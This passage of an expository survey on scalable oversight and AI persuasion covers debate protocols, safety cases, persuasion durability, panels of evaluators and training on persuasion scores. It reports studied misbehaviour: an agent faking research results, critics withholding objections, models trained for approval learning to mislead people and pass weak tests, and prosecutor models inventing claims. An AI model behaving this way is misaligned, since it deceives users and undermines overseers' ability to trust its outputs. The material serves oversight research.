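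### Asking the experts to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the critic with a collaborator. Two models that disagree look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may change its answer. A weaker model then gives a verdict. On 620 difficult questions where exactly one of the two models started with the right answer, the verdicts were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after debates between the same models.

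However, the evaluator did very little, because the two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions and it accepted their shared answer almost every time. When they agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, no opposing argument remained to expose the error. Always accepting the answer of whichever model was more accurate on that set of questions would have been right 64.6% of the time. With stronger evaluators, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

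Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are broadly honest. Their method may be a good way to get answers from such models, but agreement is a severe test only if the models would probably have kept disagreeing had the answer been wrong.

### What else has to hold

A developer who wants to rely on debate needs more than a good protocol. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what the rest of the argument would look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch, written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. Besides a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, it requires that:

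- Training has brought both debaters close to their best play. A model might deliberately avoid strategies that would earn rewards, so that training does not reinforce them. A critic could, for instance, withhold good objections that it does not want people to know about.
- People judge the final claims well enough. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but the debaters can learn to exploit a mistake that most people make.
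- A step-by-step argument can establish the truth. Some expert knowledge comes from seeing many examples, and an expert may be unable to turn it into such an argument. An arguer may also use a term in different senses in different branches, which an evaluator who sees only one branch will not notice.
- The arguments are stable for enough of the questions that matter. Otherwise the procedure may be safe but of little use.
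- The agent stays as honest in use as it was in training. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep debating its answers and retraining it throughout.
- A few errors cannot cause a disaster.

The first condition affects the critic's detection rate. A critic that catches 60% of planted errors may catch almost none of the errors it is disposed to leave alone, so a tester who relied on the 60% figure would put too much trust in arguments that survive. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this withholding but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. They also expect good human judgement to be among the hardest conditions to meet, and conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

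They propose an extra check for the agent's finished research papers. A model trained as a checker debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. As with the five critics, this helps much less if the same errors go undetected in every debate.

The last condition limits where anyone could use such a case. A company may be able to tolerate a small proportion of bad answers from a research assistant if no single answer can do much harm. A standards body deciding whether to adopt an encryption scheme cannot rely on a low average error rate, because one wrong verdict could expose everyone who uses the scheme.

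## Testing whether a changed belief lasts

In a durability test, the tester goes back to the evaluator some time after the argument and checks whether she still accepts its conclusion. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that a supplement prevents colds. Two months later he may still believe it only because he hasn't thought about it since. He might give it up if someone made him spend ten minutes looking for weaknesses in the case, or only if he read every trial of the supplement. The tester therefore has to say whether the belief is supposed to survive time, free reflection or full relevant information.

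### Running the test

Beliefs change even when nobody argues about them, so the tester needs a control group. News comes out, for example. People chosen for their strong belief in something will also tend to rate it lower the next time, because some of them were unusually confident on the day they were chosen. Suppose a chatbot argues against a theory, and a control group chats about something else. The average belief in each group, out of 100, might be:

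| Group | Before | Straight after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the argument | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| Control | 80 | 78 | 70 |

Without the control group, 15 of the 20 points, or 75%, would seem to have lasted. But compared with the control group, the argument lowered belief by 18 points at first and 5 points after two months, so 28% of its effect remained. This share is the retention ratio, the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.02 after 14 days for a conversation meant to make people more aware that they might be wrong, so the effect had not faded.

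It is better to have at least two follow-ups, because one shows the belief at only a single later time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people about their beliefs again after ten days and after two months. A long gap also makes people less likely to simply repeat an answer they remember giving.

The tester's job in between depends on the version of the test. To test whether the belief lasts over time, the tester leaves people alone and asks at the end what they have read or heard about the subject. To test whether it survives free reflection, the tester adds no information but might ask people to write down the best objection they can think of and then rate their belief again. An AI evaluator that keeps no memory between conversations can't take the first version, but it can take the other two if the tester gives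 it the original conversation.

To test whether the belief survives full information, the tester gives the same file of evidence to the people who heard the argument and to a control group that didn't. If both groups end up believing the conclusion, it has survived the evidence. If only the people who heard the argument still believe the conclusion, that is probably because they heard the argument before they saw the evidence.

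### People who drop out

Some participants leave during the conversation, and many more never answer the follow-up. If the people who resist an argument are the ones who drop out, those who remain will look easier to persuade than people in general.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) faced both problems in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot argued against some participants' conspiracy theories about the event. Others read a list of facts or debated the chatbot about whether cats or dogs make better companions. In the first experiment, 32 people left during the conversation about their theory, compared with 3 in the debate about pets and none in the group that read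 the facts.

The researchers kept the dropouts in the analysis and assumed that their beliefs had not changed. They also calculated Lee bounds, which show how much the dropouts could have affected the result. Suppose 90% of the persuaded group and all of the control group finish. The tester removes the tenth of the control group with the strongest belief and calculates the effect, then puts them back and repeats the calculation without the tenth with the weakest belief. The two results are the limits of the effect among people who would have finished in either group. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the dropouts alone can't explain the result.

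In the Trump experiment, 58.7% of believers who had discussed their theory returned for the later survey, as did 58.1% of the controls. The two groups could still have differed in what kinds of people came back, so Costello and colleagues gave more weight to those who resembled people who had not returned. Someone with an estimated 25% chance of returning counts twice as much as someone with a 50% chance. The weighting hardly changed the results of the Trump experiment, but in the Kirk experiment it reduced one effect from 3.3 points to 2.3, which was no longer statistically significant.

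### How long persuasion has lasted

In the best-known study, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, GPT-4 Turbo discussed people's own conspiracy theories with them and responded to the evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20% among the 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The effect was still there two months later, but only the first of the two experiments, with 748 people in the corrected data, included follow-ups.

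In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that an error in merging files had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers report that the corrected results have the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding therefore looks sound, though its exact figures are less certain than they first seemed.

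In 2025 many of the same researchers tried the method on 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, reports a substantial fall in belief, which the League describes as durable. An extra control group was told only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. A tester can use such a group to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of learning that someone disapproves.

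After the Trump and Kirk experiments, Costello and colleagues ran follow-up surveys about later events instead of the original belief. Two months after the attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. Among people whose theory the chatbot had argued against, the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden were about half those in the control groups. The survey after the Kirk experiment was about a shooting at a Michigan church, and the 872 people who returned showed no detectable effect. These surveys test whether scepticism spreads to new cases, so people may have kept their new view of the original event even where a survey found no effect.

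Persuasion on political questions also partly lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o argued for assigned positions on British policy, and between 36% and 42% of its immediate effect remained after a month. The estimates include only people who answered both surveys. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the truth of the conclusions can't explain why these changes lasted. Accurate arguments might still have longer-lasting effects than inaccurate ones, but the analysis does not compare the two.

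The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with champion debaters. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, models raised far more money than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

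These results suggest that beliefs change back quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. Still, a tester who re-asks after a week can't assume the result will be the same after a year.

After an argument changes a rational evaluator's belief, the belief should not predictably move back toward where it started. If it does, she either overreacted to the argument or has forgotten some of what persuaded her.

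### Careful thought and lasting error

The main theory of why some changes last is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. When people are able and motivated to do this, they judge the arguments and connect them to what they already know, and the resulting attitudes tend to last, guide behaviour and resist counterarguments. People who are distracted or uninterested rely on cues such as the speaker's confidence or the number of arguments, and their changes in attitude tend to fade.

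If the theory is right, a belief that lasts is some evidence that the evaluator thought about it. But she may have thought hard about evidence that someone selected or invented, and her conclusion may then last because she has connected it to her other beliefs.

The link between thought and durability is also weaker in practice than the theory suggests. The models kept at least as large a share of their effect as human persuaders did. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the models' long, fast messages may have left people little chance to evaluate them, which one might expect to make the effects fade sooner. Perhaps people evaluated the messages more carefully than the researchers supposed, or the number of claims made it more likely that some would stick.

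Opposite changes in belief can both last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked with a model that pushed them towards either deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, or utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. After two weeks, the deontology group had moved part of the way back but was still more deontological than at the start, while the utilitarianism group's change showed no significant decline. A tester who looked at only one of the groups might have concluded that good reasons had convinced its members.

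A durability test is more informative when the tester combines it with a both-sides test and measures how often changes towards true and false answers last. If 40% of changes towards the truth last for two months and 35% of changes towards falsehood do, then lasting that long has a likelihood ratio of only 40/35, or 1.14. An evaluator who was 50% sure that a change was towards the truth would be justified in moving to 53% after seeing it last. If only 10% of changes towards falsehood lasted, she could move to 80%.

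### Misinformation that outlives its correction

People can accept that a report was false and still reason from it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In one experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that someone had stored paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when explaining the smoke and explosions. A correction worked better if it offered another cause, such as arson, presumably because people don't like to leave an event unexplained.

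The size of the debunking effect is in dispute. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of corrections to false claims about science and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11). The 95% confidence interval, −0.04 to 0.26, included zero, so they concluded that such corrections were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

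*Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) explains that the debunking effect counts the belief a correction removes as positive and the misinformation that persists as negative. Suppose a false report raises belief in a claim from 30% to 70% and a correction then lowers it to 50%. The correction has removed 20 points and left 20, so the debunking effect is about zero, even though the correction reversed half of the increase. A tester should report the two amounts separately, so that readers can see both whether the correction helped and whether the false argument still has influence.

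A false belief can even grow stronger with time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues found that a US Army film had changed some of the soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. The usual explanation of this sleeper effect is that people first discount a message because they distrust its source, and later remember the message but forget why they distrusted it. Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed the experiments in 2004 and found that the effect appeared mainly when the message was strong and people learned of the problem with its source only after the message.

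If an evaluator hears a persuasive argument and is immediately told that the arguer was allowed to lie, this correction can reverse the effect of false persuasion. The tester should ask about the belief again weeks later, when the evaluator may have forgotten the warning.

Costello and colleagues looked for delayed effects of their chatbot after the Kirk experiment. Beyond what the immediate change in belief could explain, they estimated that the conversation lowered later belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 1.3 points and raised belief in a conspiracy behind the church shooting by 0.6 points, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. This was not a test of the classic sleeper effect, because nobody had discredited the chatbot.

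### True beliefs that fade

Someone may count through the possible positions of the car in the Monty Hall problem and correctly conclude that she should switch doors. A month later, she remembers only that two doors were left, and the chances seem equal again. Her belief has failed the durability test even though she found nothing wrong with the argument.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared people who discussed their misconception with an AI, people who read a textbook, and people who talked to an AI about something neutral. Ten days after the session, the AI discussion group believed their misconception least and the neutral group believed it most. By a later follow-up, the difference between the AI discussion and textbook groups was about 8 points and no longer statistically reliable. Both groups still did better than the neutral group, so at least part of the correction lasted,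 though the AI's advantage over the textbook may have disappeared.

To find out why a belief has faded, the tester can ask the evaluator to reconstruct the argument from memory, and then show it to her again. If she could not remember it and is convinced again, she had probably just forgotten it. If she remembers it well and can say what she now thinks is wrong with it, she has reconsidered, and only in this case is the faded belief much evidence against the argument.

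Keeping a correct belief is also different from being able to reach one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true. They did much better while an AI helped them, but their accuracy on new items that they judged alone afterwards fell by 7.7 percentage points from each session to the next. A tester who wants to know whether evaluators have learned to judge arguments should therefore include new questions in the follow-up.

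### What a fully informed person would think

The strictest test of whether a belief lasts would be to see if it survives learning everything relevant. Philosophers have used this idea to explain what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant available information, without pressure from anyone else. A man who wants a career only because his parents admired it might lose the desire once he properly imagined the work.

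Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser, who is the same person but fully informed and rational. What is good for the person is what this adviser would want him to want in his actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. The informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he craves milk.

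These accounts concern values. Brandt and Railton think informed judgement makes an answer about what someone should want correct. It has a different role when the accounts are applied to factual beliefs. Whether a drug works does not depend on what anyone would think after reading all the trials, so informed judgement is a way of finding the truth, and it can go wrong if the evidence is misleading.

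Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that there may be no single fully informed standpoint. To compare two ways of life, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, which takes more than a list of facts. For example, someone can fully appreciate life as a monk only if she has certain concerns and habits of attention, and life as a trial lawyer may require habits that rule those out. She could live one life after the other, but the first would change how she experienced the second. If she forgot the first life before starting the second, she would later have to recall both and compare them with some particular set of concerns. Rosati also asks why the judgment of someone so changed should have authority over the person she used to be.

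The objection is strongest for large choices about how to live. An evaluator can read twenty drug trials without becoming a different person, but the order in which she reads them can still determine what she believes afterward.

The order of independent evidence makes no difference to a rational evaluator, because each piece multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio, and the product is the same in any order. Suppose she starts at 50% and reads three reports. One is nine times as probable if the claim is true, and the other two are each five times as probable if it is false. Her odds end at 9 to 25, a probability of 26%.

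Now suppose that once she is more than 80% sure of something, she dismisses any report that contradicts it as unreliable. If she reads the favourable report first, she rises to 90%, dismisses the other two and stays there. If she reads an unfavourable one first, she drops to 17%, which makes her 83% sure of the opposite. She then dismisses the favourable report, accepts the other unfavourable one and ends at 4%. She has read the same three reports either way, and reading them again would not change her mind. Both beliefs would pass a test of whether they survive full information, though at least one is badly wrong.

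People may do something similar without noticing it. The freelancers who became more confident in GPT-4's answers while researching them had seen those answers before they began. An arguer that speaks first can therefore gain an advantage that later evidence doesn't remove, even if it says nothing false.

The tester can look for this by giving different evaluators the same evidence in different orders. Two orders are a good start, one beginning with the best evidence for the claim and the other with the best evidence against it. If the two groups reach very different conclusions, those conclusions depend on which evidence the evaluators saw first, and the tester still doesn't know what the evidence as a whole supports.

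## Repeating the test with different evaluators

What people already believe affects how they judge an argument. Suppose a chatbot says that a drug company hid a side effect, and its only support is that companies always put profit first. People who distrust drug companies may find this convincing, while others may not. The chatbot could have convinced the first group just as easily if the company had hidden nothing, because it relied on their distrust. If it had shown people the company's internal test results instead, both groups should have become more suspicious. A tester can look for this difference by repeating the test with people who have different beliefs or levels of knowledge.

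### Choosing the groups

The tester recruits groups that differ in prior belief, expertise or both. If all the believers are doctors and all the doubters are laypeople, the tester can't tell which difference matters, so it is better to have both doctors and laypeople on each side. This may take a lot of screening. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, started with 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics.

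A person's general outlook only roughly predicts what they think about a particular claim, so the tester should ask about both. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people's general belief about a scientific topic matched their answer to a more specific question about it only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each group then takes an ordinary both-sides test. To test a particular argument, the tester should give every group the same text. If the arguer may adapt to each group, the test shows how well it can persuade each audience, which is closer to what happens when a chatbot knows its user.

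The tester compares both where each group ended up and which way it moved. Final agreement alone can mislead, because two groups that start at 85% and 90% will still agree after an argument that moves neither.

The tester also needs about four times as many people to detect a ten-point difference between two groups' persuasion gaps as to detect a ten-point gap in everyone together.

### Why rational people may still disagree

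Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that a drug damages the liver, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. They both see a laboratory result that they agree is four times as likely if the drug damages the liver as if it doesn't. Ann's odds rise from 3 to 2 to 6 to 1, which is 86%. Ben's rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is 31%. Their log-odds have risen by the same amount, but the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to about 55. A tester who looked only at whether they accepted the claim would think the result had not changed Ben's mind at all. Three more independent results of the same strength would take Ann above 99% and Ben to 97%.

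Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study an arguer who designs an experiment to influence someone with a different prior. They assume that the two agree on how probable each result would be in each possible state of the world. They prove that one person's belief after the experiment then determines the other's, whatever the experiment was. For a yes-or-no claim, the ratio between their odds never changes, so Ann's odds are 13.5 times Ben's both before and after the laboratory result.

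A tester can use this as a check. If an argument takes people like Ann from 60% to 86%, it should take people like Ben from 10% to about 31%. If people like Ben stay at 10%, either one group has reasoned badly or the two groups disagree about what the evidence means.

Such a disagreement can even make rational people change their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose a health agency announces that the drug is safe. Ann thinks the agency is three times as likely to say this if the drug is safe, so her probability of harm falls from 60% to 33%. Ben thinks agencies mostly issue such statements when they have something to hide, and that this one is twice as likely if the drug is harmful, so his probability of harm rises from 10% to 18%. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, though at least one of them is wrong about the agency. The tester can check for this by asking people, before they see the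 announcement, how likely the agency would be to make it if the drug were safe and if it were harmful.

When a question has more than two possible answers, people can revise their views in opposite directions even if they agree about the evidence. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The bureaucrat will work harder if he expects the project to bring more benefit, which could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician thinks the benefit is probably 1. Her average estimate is 1.1, and the bureaucrat's is 1.7. She runs a pilot study that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5.

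| Result of the pilot | Politician's estimate | Bureaucrat's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| The benefit is 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The benefit is not 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.83 |

Whatever the pilot shows, one estimate rises and the other falls. The simple check on direction is therefore safe only for yes-or-no claims.

The politician chose this pilot because of the bureaucrat's prior. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it will rule out 1.5 and make him more enthusiastic, while he thinks the chance is 60%. She therefore expects the pilot to raise his estimate from 1.7 to 1.8 on average, while he expects no average change. Alonso and Câmara show that an arguer can almost always find an experiment like this if there are at least three possible values and the other person acts on his average estimate. The same pilot would probably have discouraged a bureaucrat who shared the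 politician's prior. Repeating a test with a different audience can therefore reveal that an arguer chose evidence to suit the first one.

### Mainstream and sceptical views of COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues had their two groups judge 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued each claim in either a debate or a consultancy, and people could ask it questions in both. Mainstream views did not guarantee correct answers. For example, someone who believes in masks might reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Before the debates, the mainstream group was right 64% of the time and the sceptical group 62%.

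Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy lowered it from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group and raised it from 59% to 64% in the sceptical group. Debate did 15 points better than consultancy in the mainstream group and 5 points better in the sceptical group, although the second difference could be due to chance.

The consultancies also provide a both-sides test for each group:

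| | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| People who were wrong and switched after hearing the case for the truth | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| People who were right and switched after hearing the case for the falsehood | 60.5% | 39.1% |

Arguments for true conclusions were more persuasive in both groups, so their advantage did not depend on evaluators sharing one outlook. But sceptics were much harder than the other group to talk out of a correct answer, and nearly as easy to correct when they were wrong.

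Another result counts against the possibility that the sceptics simply distrusted the AI. When the consultant defended the answer a sceptic already held, the sceptic abandoned it 28% of the time if it was wrong and 12% if it was right. For the mainstream group, both figures were about 9%. The sceptics seem to have noticed when the case for their own view was weak. However, these figures come from small numbers of sessions (the 28% is 13 out of 47), and each person took part in several.

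The researchers also gave GPT-4o their participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs and had it act as the evaluator. When the debaters knew whom they were addressing, these simulated people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the real people. But their verdicts matched the human verdicts on the same debates only 66% of the time. Two evaluators with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated, so a model told to think like a sceptic is a poor substitute for a real one.

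### True and false beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues divided people by whether their general belief about a topic was true or false. The gain from debate described earlier comes from one of their five experiments, in which 92 people read a debate and then answered the question being debated. Another 80 people had a consultancy instead of a debate.

| General belief | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
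|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 62% | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| False | 20% | 44% | 38% | 34% |

After the debate, both groups were closer to the truth but still 26 points apart, much like Ann and Ben. The change was statistically significant only for the two groups combined. Neither group gained from consultancy, yet people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Claude Sonnet 4 did worse as an evaluator. The researchers instructed it to hold either the true or the false general belief. After debates, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, so each version moved further towards the view it started with. A tester who looked only at the overall average would have missed this, because it hardly changed. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%. Some of these results may reflect how strictly a model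 follows role-play instructions, since the instructions also told it to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons.

Without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

### Panels and voting

A tester who has several evaluators can also combine their verdicts by majority vote, but this lowers accuracy if each evaluator is usually wrong. Suppose each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three will be right 65% of the time, and a vote of seven 71% of the time. But if each is right only 30% of the time, as may happen with a counterintuitive truth, a vote of three will be right 22% of the time and a vote of seven only 13%.

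Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Individual accuracy in these groups rose by only 13 points, so voting magnified the improvement. Giving more weight to confident people produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. However, that is only two more correct groups out of 72 than without the weighting.

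Voting helps much less when evaluators make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as evaluators, gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies by chance. If a panel has K members, each wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

By this measure, a panel of K evaluators with correlation ρ is equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, three evaluators are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, seven are equivalent to 1.75, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than two. The best panel of three in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, increasing panels of AI evaluators from three to seven members made no reliable difference.

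Discussion after the debate did not help people, whose accuracy went from 63% to 62%. In AI panels, the effect depended on who the members were. When all the members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right:

| Panel | Minority members who abandoned a right answer | Minority members who abandoned a wrong answer |
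|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 26% | 18% |
| Seven copies of one model | 17% | 9% |
| Three varied members | 19% | 26% |
| Seven varied members | 11% | 28% |

The members who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong, even though they were slightly more confident. The varied panels used several models and gave each member a different persona, so either difference could explain why they did better. The difference between uniform and varied panels was statistically clear with seven members but not with three. Requiring the uniform panels to reach a consensus made them significantly less accurate. A tester should therefore record each evaluator's verdict before any discussion and not count a unanimous verdict afterwards as several independent confirmations.

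### Biases that everyone shares

An argument that persuades every group may be sound, or it may exploit a weakness they all share. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), a talk on supervising capable AI systems, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute says that debaters can steer an argument towards an evaluator's blind spots.

Suppose an evaluator judges 95% of claims correctly. If her errors are random, a dishonest debater benefits from one only about 5% of the time, whatever it argues about. But if she is always wrong about one kind of claim, such as claims about conditional probabilities, the debater can try to make every debate depend on a claim of that kind. It might then win most debates, even though her average accuracy is still 95%.

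Voudouris suggests having a jury judge the debate. If jurors have different blind spots, they can outvote a mistaken juror. If they all share a blind spot, they will all be wrong, and their agreement will make the error look more credible. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata emphasise, in a later paper, how a jury performs on the worst claims debaters could steer it towards. A test with a fixed set of questions measures only average performance. To get closer to the worst case, the tester can let the arguer choose its own strategy and practise on one jury, then see whether the same strategy works on a jury of different people.

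Some rhetorical tricks seem to work on people in general. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's speeches, for example by making them longer or adding jargon or logical fallacies. The alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only alterations that had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so tricks that weren't screened this way might have less effect.

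Having an opponent present did not remove the effect, and only 30% of people could say which side had used the trick. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of everyone else.

A tester who repeated this experiment with lawyers, students and retired people might find the same effect in each group, but that would not show that the altered arguments were sound. Testing arguments for both sides in every group would expose the trick, because it helps the false side too. This check is not enough when a bias favours one particular answer. Nearly everyone finds the false answer to the Monty Hall problem more natural, so the false side could win in every group. The tester then needs evidence that does not depend on anyone's intuition, such as a simulation.

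### Arguments that only experts accept

An argument can also be sound and convince only a few specialists. Most people can't follow a correct proof about lattices, so reading it gives them no good reason to change their minds. The same can happen when the evaluator is a model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest evaluator, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them the evaluator had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate beats consultancy only if the evaluator is above a certain level of ability.

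The difficulty is that an argument may also convince only specialists because they share an outlook. Astrologers know far more about astrology than other people do, and they accept arguments that nobody else does. To distinguish knowledge from outlook, the tester can give each group a mix of valid arguments and arguments with planted errors, all for conclusions that the specialists would like to be true. The results might look like this:

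| Group | Valid arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 30% | 30% |
| Specialists with relevant knowledge | 85% | 20% |
| Specialists with only a shared outlook | 85% | 80% |

The second and third groups accept the same share of valid arguments, but only the second group can tell them from flawed ones. For an argument of this kind, the tester should give the second group's verdict much more weight than the laypeople's and not expect the groups to agree.

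The tester should decide who counts as a specialist before seeing the verdicts. Otherwise someone who likes the conclusion can dismiss every critic as unqualified. It also helps to include specialists who expected the opposite conclusion or would lose something if the argument were right. HAWK's designers had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack on their scheme, so their decision to withdraw the scheme was stronger evidence that the attack was sound than a rival team's approval would have been.

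## Using the tests as a training signal

A developer can use a model's score on one of these tests to train the model to do better on it. Training favours anything that raises the score, including changes that have nothing to do with truth. When the score rises but what the developer wanted to measure doesn't improve, researchers call it Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart. When a model learns to do this in training, they also call it reward hacking.

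### Training for approval

The simplest approach is to reward a model for winning approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human raters to supply the rewards. Afterwards, 45 people had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

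| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made them better at making wrong answers look right. On programming tasks, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests themselves. The trained model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and still passed such tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set.

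When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was what the original reward measured.

Rewarding persuasion directly has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models as prosecutors, using the records of 1,121 trials at London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in the juror's probability of conviction. When the juror started at 10%, the two prosecutors raised that probability to averages of 47% and 59% before training, and both raised it to 96% after training. If 10% had been an accurate prior, no honest selection of evidence could have raised a rational juror's average probability that far. After training, the prosecutors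 also invented more than six claims per trial, compared with about one before.

Training against a more sceptical juror made lying more frequent. One model gave false information in 73% of trials after training against a juror who began at 50%, and in nearly all trials after training against one who began at 10%. Making evaluators harder to convince is therefore not enough, because a model that gets no reward for honest arguments has more reason to try dishonest ones.

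Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic. This cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the models ended up only about a quarter more persuasive than when they started. Coercion fell more than distortion did. A single model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the remaining tactics, so part of the drop may have come from prosecutors learning to use tactics it did not detect. In a separate experiment, prosecutors trained to spot invented claims learned to do so almost perfectly but kept using about as many bad tactics as before.

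### Rewarding the persuasion gap

A developer might instead reward the model for being more persuasive when it defends the truth. Let T be the evaluators' average probability for the true answer after the model has defended it, and F the same for the false answer. A simple reward is

R = T − wF,

where the weight w sets how much the model loses by making falsehoods convincing. If w is 0, the model earns its reward by persuading people of truths in any way it can, including flattery. If w is 1, the reward is the persuasion gap.

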